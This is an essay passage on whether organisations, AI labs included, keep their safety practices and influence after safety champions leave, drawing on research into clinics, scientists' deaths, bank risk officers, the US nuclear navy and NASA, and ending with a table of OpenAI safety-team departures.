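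In very small organisations, it is also hard to separate the effects of losing a champion from those of losing a member of staff. Martinez Leal, Siddiqi and colleagues (2024), in *Enablers and Inhibitors to Implementing Tobacco Cessation Interventions within Homeless-Serving Agencies*, studied a programme to help homeless people in Texas stop smoking. Each of three agencies relied on a champion who volunteered for the role without extra pay. The agencies were keen at first but implemented the programme only to a limited extent, which the researchers attributed mainly to a shortage of resources. One agency had a staff of three, so if its champion left, it would also lose a third of its workforce. The researchers' own move to another university also interrupted the project for three months.

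Martin and colleagues found a case with a better outcome when they interviewed 20 people about four attempts to improve care at clinics in Quebec and Ontario. In one, a champion left and the replacement knew less, but several other champions remained, ready to help the new employee learn and to keep the existing procedures going. The departure delayed new procedures but didn't end the old ones. The clinic apparently lost knowledge for a while, but kept enough of the relationships and drive to recover.

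The arithmetic of the earlier example also favours having several champions. Suppose each of Jonas's colleagues would get a warning acted on 24 per cent of the time. If two of them pursue the same danger independently, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42

and four would together do about as well as Jonas did alone. But colleagues are seldom fully independent. If all four report to a manager who dislikes bad news, they may all fail for the same reason.

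Martin and colleagues' case is encouraging but not typical, because the researchers chose clinics where a champion had stood out. They also noted that turnover can help when the person who leaves was strongly resisting the change. Similarly, when a safety champion's opponents resign, a lab may become more cautious for a time even though nobody has been persuaded.

Champions can also keep a practice going when other people leave. *Long‐Term, Low‐Maintenance, and Impactful* looks back on a trial of drug-free pain care. One participant thought that the nurses who championed the approach were probably the ones who would mentor new nurses. Such mentoring was crucial during the pandemic, when staff were constantly leaving. If a champion leaves first, later departures may do more harm because nobody teaches the newcomers.

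A lab may earn a good deal more if it stops delaying its releases, whereas the clinics in these programmes did not earn large sums by abandoning cancer screening, though clinicians sometimes complained about the time and cost. When a safety champion leaves a lab, the practice they supported can therefore fade through neglect, as it would in a clinic, and other people may also have reasons to end it sooner. However, a large lab has more money and more specialists than a rural clinic, so it should find technical knowledge easier to replace.

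### The champion paradox

An Australian study published in 2026 suggests that some of the damage begins long before a champion leaves. It examined three organisations that had spent at least ten years using the Abecedarian Approach Australia, a set of teaching strategies for young children. They were a city charity, a state government programme in remote communities, and a government-led programme involving several sectors. The researchers interviewed 25 people, from senior leaders to teaching staff, and looked for patterns that recurred in all three. In Geng and Stark's *Behind the Paper* (2026), an interview about the study, co-author Hannah Stark recalls that people's accounts often centred on one person whose arrival and departure had each changed the programme.

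The researchers called this the champion paradox. The qualities that make champions effective can also make a programme fragile, and they proposed three mechanisms to explain how:

- **Knowledge concentration:** expertise builds up in a few individuals instead of in the organisation's procedures.
- **Dependency creation:** colleagues come to rely on the champion to check quality, solve problems and keep the programme going.
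- **System capacity prevention:** the champion's success hides the need to train others or write things down.

Each mechanism strengthens the others. If one person at a lab always knows how to interpret a borderline result, colleagues bring every such result to that person, so only that person gains more experience. Releases go smoothly, so no manager sees a reason to pay for a manual or a second expert. The lab discovers the problem when it loses the champion, who was the person best able to fix it.

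One participant said that after a champion left, knowledge of the programme became "whisperings" that grew weaker and less deliberate as people passed them on. This suggests that the loss is gradual. Staff who learned directly from the champion may still do the work well, but the people they train may do it slightly less well, and it could be several years before anyone notices.

The study can't establish how common the paradox is. All three organisations had kept the programme going for at least a decade, so any dependence they had developed had not destroyed it. The sample included no organisations that had collapsed when a champion left, and none that had never had a champion. People may also exaggerate a well-liked former colleague's importance in hindsight. Stark described the paradox as a provisional theory, and stressed that champions were essential in the early stages, when few people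 had the necessary expertise.

Still, the mechanisms seen in nursery teaching could also operate in AI labs, because they require only a capable person and busy managers, and labs have plenty of both. Labs store much of their work as code and test results, which should limit how much knowledge is concentrated in one person. But they can't record a chief executive's trust in the same way, and if a champion's judgement is always good enough, the chief executive has little reason to get to know anyone else's.

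Stark suggested several ways to detect dependence on a champion before it causes harm. An organisation can check how many people understand the programme, whether it has written procedures for passing knowledge on, and what happened to quality when earlier champions left. It can also work through what would happen if a current champion left. For example, a lab could ask who would have objected to its last three releases if one researcher had been on holiday.

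### Evidence from unexpected deaths

Interviews can't easily separate the effect of a departure from the effect of whatever caused it. A champion may leave because a programme is already failing, which makes the departure look more damaging than it was. Economists have partly solved this problem by studying scientists who died suddenly while still active, since their deaths were unrelated to how well their colleagues' work was going.

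Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who had died suddenly at 67 or younger. They compared these scientists' coauthors with similar researchers whose own eminent coauthors had not died. After a death, the coauthors' publications, weighted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The average star had worked with 47 coauthors, so if these were all equally productive, the total loss was about as large as if

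47 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4 to 47 × 0.08 ≈ 3.8

of them had stopped publishing altogether. This is in addition to the star's own lost work.

The decline became statistically significant only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues thought that coauthors might take this long to use up the star's last ideas, or to need a new grant. A lab that checked its safety work only six months after a champion left might therefore miss a similarly delayed decline, although the effects could appear sooner because AI research moves faster.

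Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas. Those who studied the topics most similar to the star's did worst, with a decline of 12.2 per cent. Coauthors also lost more when the star's papers had been highly cited, but not when the star had received unusually large grants. Coauthors of stars with ties to the government's grant panels did not suffer more than others, as they should have if stars had mainly helped through their connections. Nor did coauthors who worked in the same place as the star. The researchers acknowledged that their data could not rule out every kind of favour, such as influence with journal editors.

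Not every productive scientist leaves such a gap. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died. He measured the immunologists' productivity by their publications and citations, and their helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in papers. The table shows how the quality of coauthors' output changed after a death, compared with the change after the death of someone of average productivity and helpfulness.

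| | Average productivity | High productivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Very helpful** | 14 per cent lower | 16 per cent lower |
| **Average helpfulness** | The baseline | No distinguishable change |

After a helpful colleague died, coauthors published as many papers as before, but the papers were worse. The death of a productive colleague who gave little help hardly affected the quality of their work. Losing criticism and advice mattered more than losing materials or technical assistance. Oettl's explanation is that the benefit of advice is harder to replace and doesn't last once the adviser has gone. Coauthors can still use a sample after the colleague who supplied it has died.

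This implies that a researcher who designs brilliant safety tests alone may leave a smaller gap in a lab than one who reads everyone else's test plans and finds the mistakes, though the first will probably be more famous. Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of helpfulness, since authors may thank powerful colleagues out of politeness. But if politeness explained all the thanks, we wouldn't expect the quality of the authors' work to fall when the people they thanked died.

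*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) provides evidence from outside universities. It uses American tax and patent records to study inventors who had lost a co-inventor to an early death. Eight years later, the survivors' earnings were about 4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and their citation-weighted patent count was about 15 per cent lower. The effect came from close-knit teams. The paper concludes that people who invent together build up something valuable through shared experience that neither can take to a new partner.

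Azoulay and colleagues put less weight on working relationships, because they found that the closest collaborators of scientists who died did not do significantly worse than other collaborators. The difference may arise because senior academics run their own laboratories and can continue without any one coauthor, whereas many inventors depend on the same few partners for years. Safety teams at AI labs are probably more like the inventors, because their members work for one employer on shared systems.

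A good example can also outlast the person who set it. Samila, Oettl and Hasan (2021), in *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties*, studied 11,084 pairs of immunologists, some of whom had unexpectedly lost a third collaborator. The remaining two kept working together if the third had been helpful; otherwise, the probability that they would collaborate again fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. The benefit of a helpful third was greatest when that person had high status and the other two had no history of being helpful. The researchers also found signs that helpful people made their coauthors more helpful, so the remaining two may have learned to work this way from the third and continued after losing them.

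If the same is true of speaking up, a lab may still have several people who question results after it loses a respected champion who taught cautious colleagues to do so. But an employee who objects to a release can lose a manager's goodwill, while a scientist who helps a coauthor rarely risks much, so speaking up may spread more slowly than helping does.

These studies of deaths measured papers, patents, earnings and collaborations, but not influence over decisions. A safety champion might not improve any of the measured outcomes, and might even reduce the number of papers by insisting on more checks. The studies are therefore good evidence that organisations lose knowledge and relationships when someone dies, and some evidence that the example a person set can outlast them. They provide very little evidence about the loss of credibility with leaders or of the drive to keep raising an issue,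 which may matter more at a lab.

### When a loss makes room for others

Star scientists can also keep others out of their fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied research fields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The star's collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, these outsiders' extra papers had made up for the collaborators' missing ones. The extra papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited.

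Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous person, since the increase was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. The stars had not usually blocked anyone deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel, and another three had been journal editors. The increase also tended to be smaller where the star's former collaborators formed a tight group or controlled funding, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

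An admired safety champion could have the same effect on colleagues. Suppose the champion believes biological weapons are by far the most serious danger, while a younger researcher is more worried about models deceiving their users. The younger researcher may keep quiet because disagreeing with the lab's most trusted voice on safety seems presumptuous or disloyal. If the champion leaves, the lab may begin to take deception seriously. It could then be less able to resist a launch but understand better what might go wrong.

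However, a scientist can enter a field by writing a paper about it, whereas a newcomer at a lab needs a manager to provide a salary and computing time. If the manager spends the money on a product instead, nobody takes up the champion's work. Even in science, the gain was smaller than it looked, because the newcomers wrote more in the dead star's field but less elsewhere, and their total output did not increase. A lab whose staff moved from security to the departed champion's project might likewise be neglecting security.

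The effects of hiring a star are mixed too. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found in *Why Stars Matter* that when a university department hired one, its existing members did not become more productive overall. Those who worked on related subjects became more productive, but others became less so. The department benefited mainly because its later recruits were better. If losing a star has the opposite effect, a lab might see little overall change in the productivity of its current safety staff, but later get fewer applications from the best candidates. This is speculative, because a star's reputation could keep attracting people for years.

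### Who leaves first

Champions usually choose to resign, unlike the people who died in these studies, so the damage is harder to measure. Suppose a chief executive accepts 60 per cent of a champion's requests for more tests. After an argument about a launch, she accepts only 20 per cent, and the champion resigns. She then accepts 15 per cent of the successor's requests. A comparison of the champion's best years with the successor's first year would show a fall of 45 percentage points, but 40 of these came before the resignation, when the champion still worked at the lab but had already lost most of their influence.

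Unlike people who die, people who resign can spend a month explaining their work to a successor and answer questions afterwards, as far as their former employer and any new one allow. They can also persuade colleagues to follow them. A planned departure could therefore do either less harm or considerably more harm than a sudden death.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people an organisation most needs may be the first to go. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that when an organisation is getting worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). He argued that Nigeria's railways remained poor despite competition from lorries because the lorries gave the customers who would have complained most loudly an easy way out, and the state-owned railway could survive without their money. Similarly, if the parents who care most about education move their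 children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to demand better teaching.

Part of the argument can be expressed in a simple formula, which is not Hirschman's own. Let Q be how careful a lab is, Qₐ how careful another employer is, and θ how much a researcher values each extra unit of care. Let p be the chance that the researcher can make the lab more careful by an amount Δ, and c the cost of moving. The researcher leaves if

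θ(Qₐ − Q − pΔ) > c

Suppose the lab scores 50 out of 100 for care, the other employer scores 60, and moving costs £100,000. Jonas values each point at £20,000 and a less worried colleague values it at £5,000. If neither has any hope of changing the lab, the 10-point gain from moving is worth £200,000 to Jonas and £50,000 to the colleague, so only Jonas leaves.

When safety champions leave, a lab can lose a far larger share of the safety concerns raised than of its staff. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 researchers raise 60 per cent of all safety concerns, and each of the ten raises the same number. If five of them leave, the lab loses 5 per cent of its researchers and 30 per cent of the concerns. Its leaders might mistake the drop in concerns for an improvement in safety.

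But the argument depends on conditions that don't always hold. One is that the alternative is better in the respect people care about. If the other employer scores only 45 but pays £50,000 more than it costs to move, the less worried colleague leaves and Jonas stays. A safety researcher at the most careful lab may have nowhere better to go, except perhaps a nonprofit or a government institute, which will have no power over that lab's releases.

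People may also stay if they expect to succeed. If Jonas has a 40 per cent chance of raising the lab's score by 20 points, then pΔ is 8, and moving is worth only

£20,000 × (60 − 50 − 8) = £40,000

to him, which is less than it costs. Hirschman thought that loyalty worked partly like this, by keeping people in an organisation long enough to try to improve it. A chief executive who occasionally accepts a delay may therefore keep champions who would leave one who never did. Unfortunately, a chief executive could also keep them by making promises that she does not intend to fulfil.

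A further condition is that leaving must allow people to escape the problem. Parents who choose a private school take their child out of the bad one, but a researcher who fears that a lab's model could cause a catastrophe is exposed to that danger wherever they work. Hirschman recognised that people in this position may stay, and may feel less able to leave the worse things become. He criticised American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government but did not resign. In his account, such a dissenter could become accepted as the person who always objects, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety champion who stays at a lab can lose most of their usefulness in the same way.

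A champion can sometimes achieve more by resigning than by staying. Hirschman argued that objections carry more weight when leaders know people might leave, so one respected researcher's resignation may make them listen more carefully to the next person who threatens to go. This works only if the leaders would mind losing that person. Hirschman also described organisations that were content to lose their most demanding customers, because they could then carry on as before. The leaders of a lab behind schedule may feel the same about a champion who keeps asking for delays. If that champion joins a more careful competitor, the competitor gains some of the knowledge the lab has lost, and the public is worse off only if the champion would have achieved more by staying.

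## Does a successor in the same post regain the influence?

A company can usually fill a vacant safety post within months, and the successor gets the post's formal powers at once. If leaders listen to people because of their rank, the successor soon regains most of the champion's influence. If they listen only to people who have earned their trust, this may take years. AI labs have not had safety posts long enough to settle the question, but banks, the US Navy and NASA have had comparable posts for much longer.

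### Weber on turning a leader's authority into an office

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described how a group tries to keep a leader's authority after the leader has gone. He distinguished legal, traditional and charismatic authority. According to Talcott Parsons's introduction to Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, people have legal authority only as holders of an office, and beyond its limits they have no more authority than anybody else. Traditional authority rests on custom, like that of a hereditary chief. Charismatic authority comes from followers' belief that a particular person has extraordinary gifts. Weber saw it as a relationship between leader and followers more than a trait of the leader, according to LibreTexts' *Charismatic Authority*, so nobody inherits it automatically.

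Followers who want to continue must therefore attach the leader's authority to somebody or something else, a process Weber called routinisation. They can search for a person with the right signs, rely on a revelation, accept the old leader's choice, let the leader's staff choose, turn to the leader's family, or attach the authority to an office. Swatos, in an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a church that treats the office of priest as sacred, so that a priest's official acts count as holy whatever the priest's moral character.

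A leader's followers have practical reasons to want the influence to pass to a successor. Heller's *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History* explains that, in Weber's account, the disciples want to control recruitment and keep the economic opportunities the leader has created for them. Their position is precarious while it depends on one person. The staff of a safety team have a similar interest, because their jobs are more secure in a permanent department than if they depend on one scientist's friendship with the chief executive.

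Weber thought organisations gained a great deal from offices, including continuity, precision and knowledge of the files, but lost the charismatic leader's ability to break with established rules and persuade people to do what no rule required. An official works within the rules, and the office carries authority whether or not its holder has the gifts that first earned it. Weber also expected conflict, because followers don't easily forget the original leader. A new head of safety may face this if colleagues keep mentioning what the last one would have done.

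Unlike prophets, safety champions usually earn leaders' trust by making sound judgements, and a successor can do the same. We also can't use Weber's theory to work out how much authority an office carries before its holder has earned any trust. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in banks.

### The rank of risk officers at American banks

A bank's chief risk officer oversees risk across the company and often has to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses grow when they take more risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether banks that gave this officer a higher rank had smaller losses. They studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and collected details of the groups' risk management by hand from company filings for 1994 to 2009.

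Ellul and Yerramilli combined six measures into an index. Four concern the officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether at least one independent member has experience in banking or finance, and whether it meets more often than the average risk committee. The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to weight the measures according to how they varied together, so they did not have to decide which mattered most.

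The pay measure is partly guesswork, because companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. When the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli took the ratio for the fifth-best-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point. This must exaggerate the rank of some fairly junior officers. The researchers argued that such errors would make a real effect of rank harder to find.

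Their main outcome was tail risk, the average daily loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The average was 4.7 per cent. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its tail risk in the following year was 13.2 per cent lower. For an average bank, that would reduce the loss on a bad day to

4.7 × (1 − 0.132) ≈ 4.1 per cent

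A comparison between different banks, instead of the same bank at different times, gave a smaller reduction of 5.4 per cent.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and lower tail risk in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks, which held disproportionately many. Adding ten investment firms to the sample, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, did not change the main findings on share returns and tail risk.

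The share of banks in the sample with a chief risk officer rose from 40 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent by 2008, so having the post can't explain why some banks did better that year. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* attributes the spread of risk management in banking partly to regulators' hopes of controlling uncertainty. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks had appointed powerless officers just to satisfy regulators. If all of them had done so, their index should not have predicted losses.

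### Did rank reduce the losses?

A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and promote its risk officer, without the promotion affecting the loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Their attitude to risk apparently changed little after the crisis.

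Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any attitude that stays the same, but not the effect of a change, such as a frightened board that cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, which should have affected a bank's own index without directly affecting its later risks. Many banks had strengthened their risk management in those years, after the Russian crisis and a change in American banking law, and a bank's index tended to follow its peers'. The part of the index that the peers' behaviour predicted was still associated with lower tail risk between 2001 and 2010.

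This test works only if the peers' behaviour affected a bank's later losses in no other way, but banks of the same size may also have entered the same new businesses after the law changed. In a further test, Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for each bank's tail risk in the previous two years, in case past losses had shaped both the index and later risks, and the result held. They concluded only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their findings.

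For a successor, it matters more whether the officer's rank or the board's oversight produced the benefit. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits during the crisis. The lower tail risk, smaller share of bad loans and better share returns seemed to come mainly from the board committee. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither component on its own predicted tail risk. The study is therefore better evidence for rank and board oversight together than for the officer's rank alone.

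High pay may also result from standing. A chief executive who trusts the risk officer has a reason to promote that person into the top five, and might offer the next officer less. Ellul and Yerramilli tracked banks, not individual officers, so they could not test what happened to a bank's losses when a trusted officer left and a stranger took over at the same rank.

### Two British banks with equal rank and unequal influence

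Risk managers with the same formal position can have very different influence. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) studied the risk management groups of two British banks they called Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people at Anglo noticed their group outside its areas of expertise.

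Mikes and colleagues attributed the difference to four skills, and Saxon's risk managers were strong in all of them. They kept looking for important issues where a risk manager could add something. They built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that carried their expertise to other parts of the bank. They included business managers' insights in these tools while keeping control of the design, and they made the results understandable to people without their training. Anglo's group had only some of these skills.

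A quarterly report can help risk managers get a hearing. Suppose a risk manager warns the head of lending that too many of the bank's loans depend on house prices. If the risk manager only mentions this in a corridor, the head of lending may be too busy that day to give it much attention. If the share of such loans appears in a report that executives discuss every three months, somebody has to explain why it has risen. The head of lending will also find it awkward to dismiss the figure as a risk manager's obsession if she helped to choose it. Risk managers also gain from deciding what the report measures, because executives then start their discussion from the risk managers' account of the problem.

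A successor can inherit such a tool. The next report is due in March no matter who writes it, and executives already expect to discuss it. But the successor has to know which new danger belongs in it and keep the business managers willing to contribute. If people keep filling in the report but nobody reads it, it no longer gives the successor influence. For a while, tools seem to preserve more of a person's standing than a title does, but somebody has to maintain them.

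The comparison draws on only two cases, so other explanations are hard to rule out. Saxon's executives may have been more willing to listen from the beginning, which would have given its risk managers more chances to build tools and practise working with others. Mikes and colleagues also argued that experts' roles must fit the organisation's strategy and structure, and that two of the skills are enough in some situations. An influential group also doesn't necessarily make an organisation safer, because it can be wrong about which risks matter.

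The findings from the American and British banks are compatible if rank gives a newcomer a better start. Suppose a chief executive thinks a new risk manager is either a good judge, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a mediocre one, who is right 60 per cent of the time. Each time the manager turns out to be right, the odds in favour of "good judge" grow by a factor of

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

If she starts with even odds and wants to be 90 per cent sure, which means odds of 9 to 1, the manager must be right six times in a row. If the bank is known for choosing its senior risk managers carefully, she may start at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Two correct judgements are then enough, because

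4 × 1.5² = 9

If the manager with the better start learns the outcome of two such judgements a year, she needs one year instead of three. A mistake divides the odds by four, which cancels more than three correct judgements, so even a highly ranked newcomer can lose the advantage quickly. A title helps only while people believe the organisation gives it to good judges.

### Rickover's successors in the nuclear navy

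Admiral Hyman Rickover spent about three decades running Naval Reactors, the US Navy programme that designs and oversees the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. According to the foreword of Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, nobody looking at the new students at the Naval Academy in 1918 would have picked him as the only one to become a full admiral. He built his power through technical mastery, close personal control of staff and suppliers, and allies in Congress. He also held posts in the navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, so neither could easily overrule him.

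When Rickover retired at the start of 1982, President Ronald Reagan turned much of this arrangement into rules. The stated purpose of Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982) is "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" that the programme had developed. One person must direct both halves of the programme, in the Navy and the Department of Energy, and must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. An officer who becomes director is nominated for the rank of admiral. The director can go directly to the secretaries of both departments, supervises the reactor laboratories, and has a say in choosing, training and assigning the people who operate the reactors.

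The director's term is eight years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls this a minimum, but the order allows the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy to end or extend the term if they both agree. The Navy therefore cannot remove a director for refusing to approve a reactor unless the Secretary of Energy consents. A new director has to earn the secretaries' trust, but one who stays for eight years will probably outlast several of them, and each new secretary then has to earn the trust of a director who already knows the job better than anyone else involved.

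In 1984 Congress passed a law that keeps the order in force "until changed by law" (the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2023)), so a president can no longer simply withdraw it. Congress again left the order in force when it gave the functions of the civilian half to a Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors (the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*). In December 2025 it enacted the same protection again, in the part of the code that covers the armed forces (the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025)).

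The programme appears to have kept its authority under Rickover's successors. By 2003 the nuclear navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Some of those years were under Rickover, though, and good engineering may explain the record better than anyone's influence. There is more direct evidence that outsiders still treated the director as an authority on safety more than twenty years after Rickover left. SpaceNews reported that members of Congress held a hearing after the Columbia accident on how NASA could reform its safety organisation, and one of their expert witnesses was Admiral Frank Bowman, who held Rickover's old job.

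This is good evidence that an office can carry a great deal of authority from one holder to the next. It is weaker evidence about safety advisers, because the director of Naval Reactors has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over the technical decisions and doesn't need to persuade somebody else to make them. A new director with less personal standing than Rickover could still refuse to accept a faulty reactor.

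Weber's idea of what gets lost also fits the case fairly well. Reagan's order protects practices that already existed, many of which Rickover had created against resistance and without any rule requiring him to. His successors inherited the authority to maintain his system, but we can't tell from the record whether any of them could have built it, or could have changed it as much as he would have if the dangers had changed.

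### NASA's safety offices before the Columbia accident

NASA gave its safety officials higher rank without giving them much more influence. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

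NASA had been reforming its safety offices for decades. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a head of safety who would report to NASA's chief and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the post but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff still depended on other parts of the agency for money. In 1990 the government's auditors found that NASA still did not have "an independent and effective safety organization".

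By 2003 the safety office at NASA headquarters had considerable power on paper, because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But the manager of the shuttle programme, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety. He also organised a review before each launch that was supposed to give headquarters an independent assessment, although it partly covered his own work.

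NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff were on the teams that assessed the foam strike and managed the mission, but they were "largely silent". The board attributed this silence to their lack of technical capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. Safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis without checking it or argue in a meeting against people who almost always had more information.

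The engineers who were worried about the wing, by contrast, had relevant knowledge but little access to the people in charge. Managers refused their request for pictures of the damage, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence most likely to prove it. They briefed a group of engineers and managers for 40 minutes, but the mission's leaders discussed the subject for three minutes. Other engineers described their concerns in e-mails that never reached those leaders.

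A botched succession was part of the failure in the Columbia case. Boeing engineers at Huntington Beach in California had been responsible for a computer model that estimated damage from debris. Boeing moved the work to Houston, but few of the experienced engineers were willing to move. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the loss of experience would increase the risk to flights until the end of 2003. The handover plan was incomplete and the replacements' training was uneven. Columbia's last mission was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from Huntington Beach.

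The replacements then had to judge a piece of debris about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Neither they nor the managers asked the old team for help. The replacements had inherited the job and the software, but apparently not the knowledge of when to distrust the result. Unlike the coauthors of scientists who died, they could still have asked their predecessors, who might have cautioned them.

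### What separates the two programmes

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the shuttle programme with Naval Reactors. The table lists the differences most relevant to whether leaders followed safety advice.

| | Naval Reactors | NASA's shuttle safety offices |
|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | The director must know naval reactors from experience, and staff train continually | NASA cut its own safety expertise, and careers in safety lost prestige |
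| **Information** | The director supervises the laboratories, and staff have several ways to report a problem | The safety offices relied on analysis by the programme they were checking |
| **Tenure** | Eight years, unless two secretaries agree otherwise | Repeated reorganisations and staff cuts disrupted the safety work |
| **Budget** | The people who set technical requirements don't depend on programme managers for money | Programmes bought safety services, so they paid the people who checked them |
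| **Leaders** | Leaders ask for objections and worry when there are none | Mission leaders announced that the foam was harmless before the analysis was complete |

Expertise and control of information are hard to separate in practice. Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement and moves its key people between headquarters and the field, so a new director can find out why a rule exists before a manager asks for an exception to it. NASA also had plenty of data, but much of it was in databases that only specialists could use, so a safety official could have had trouble finding a waiver to challenge. The shuttle had 4,222 components or hazards in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy it and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36 per cent of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

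NASA's safety office knew what a strong safety programme looked like but did not have the money or authority to build one. *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), part of a joint study by NASA and the Navy, records that the office began examining the Navy's submarine safety programme in August 2002, six months before the Columbia accident. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident since 1996, while NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers.

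Budgets affect influence even when nobody makes a threat. If a programme buys 20 safety reviews a year from an office and can buy 15 next year, everyone in the office knows that a colleague may lose their job if a review irritates the programme. The office can stay honest and still be too cautious about which arguments it makes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought such pressure could influence safety discussions unintentionally, which makes it hard for either side to detect.

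The board also found that attentive leaders mattered. The leader of Columbia's mission management team looked up the reasoning that had allowed NASA to keep flying after an earlier foam strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail, but the team still treated the foam as a maintenance problem. At a hearing reported by SpaceNews, Admiral Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, said he wanted a regular process for settling such disputes, so that NASA would not have to rely on top managers stepping in once pressure over cost and schedule returned. But NASA already had many processes, and its staff followed some of them so closely that they spent at least as much time on the correct procedure for requesting pictures as on why anyone wanted them.

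Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered most. The board chose the Navy's programmes for comparison because they had good records, and a search for well-run programmes that still had accidents might have found some of the same features. Reactors and spacecraft also fail in different ways. A shrinking budget may have been the underlying problem at NASA, since it could have reduced the agency's expertise, its safety staff and its managers' patience with delays all at once.

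These differences could also compound over several successions. A strong office attracts able people, whose good decisions give leaders a reason to listen to whoever comes next. A weak office struggles to recruit, and leaders who have learned to ignore it may never notice when it hires somebody good. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described culture as a force that can persist after an organisation moves its key people to other jobs. Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003) reports that the board found flawed practices had lasted for 20 years and contributed to both shuttle accidents. A talented new head of safety at NASA in 2002 would have inherited colleagues who were used to deciding without the safety office. Rickover's successors, by contrast, took over an office whose approval everyone already expected to need.

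## What happened at AI labs after prominent safety researchers left?

The nuclear navy kept Rickover's office when he retired, but OpenAI has often closed safety teams as their leaders left or changed jobs. It closed three between May 2024 and October 2026, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth. The table below draws mainly on Gizmodo's timeline of safety departures, the newsletter Obsolete, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

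| Date | Who left the post | Who followed | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, heads of Superalignment | Nobody as head of the team; John Schulman led alignment until August | OpenAI closed the team |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | The team continued |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Nobody | OpenAI split his team among others, including a new Mission Alignment team |
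| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | The teams continued |
| About March 2025 | Candela | Apparently nobody until Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 | Several teams shared the testing, and the Safety Advisory Group took over governance |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, head of Mission Alignment | Nobody | OpenAI closed the team |
| July 2026 | Heidecke | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | Safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, who also runs research |
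| Late July 2026 | Scandinaro | Separate leaders for each kind of risk, reporting to Jain | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team; OpenAI denies it |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers | No successors reported | Unknown |
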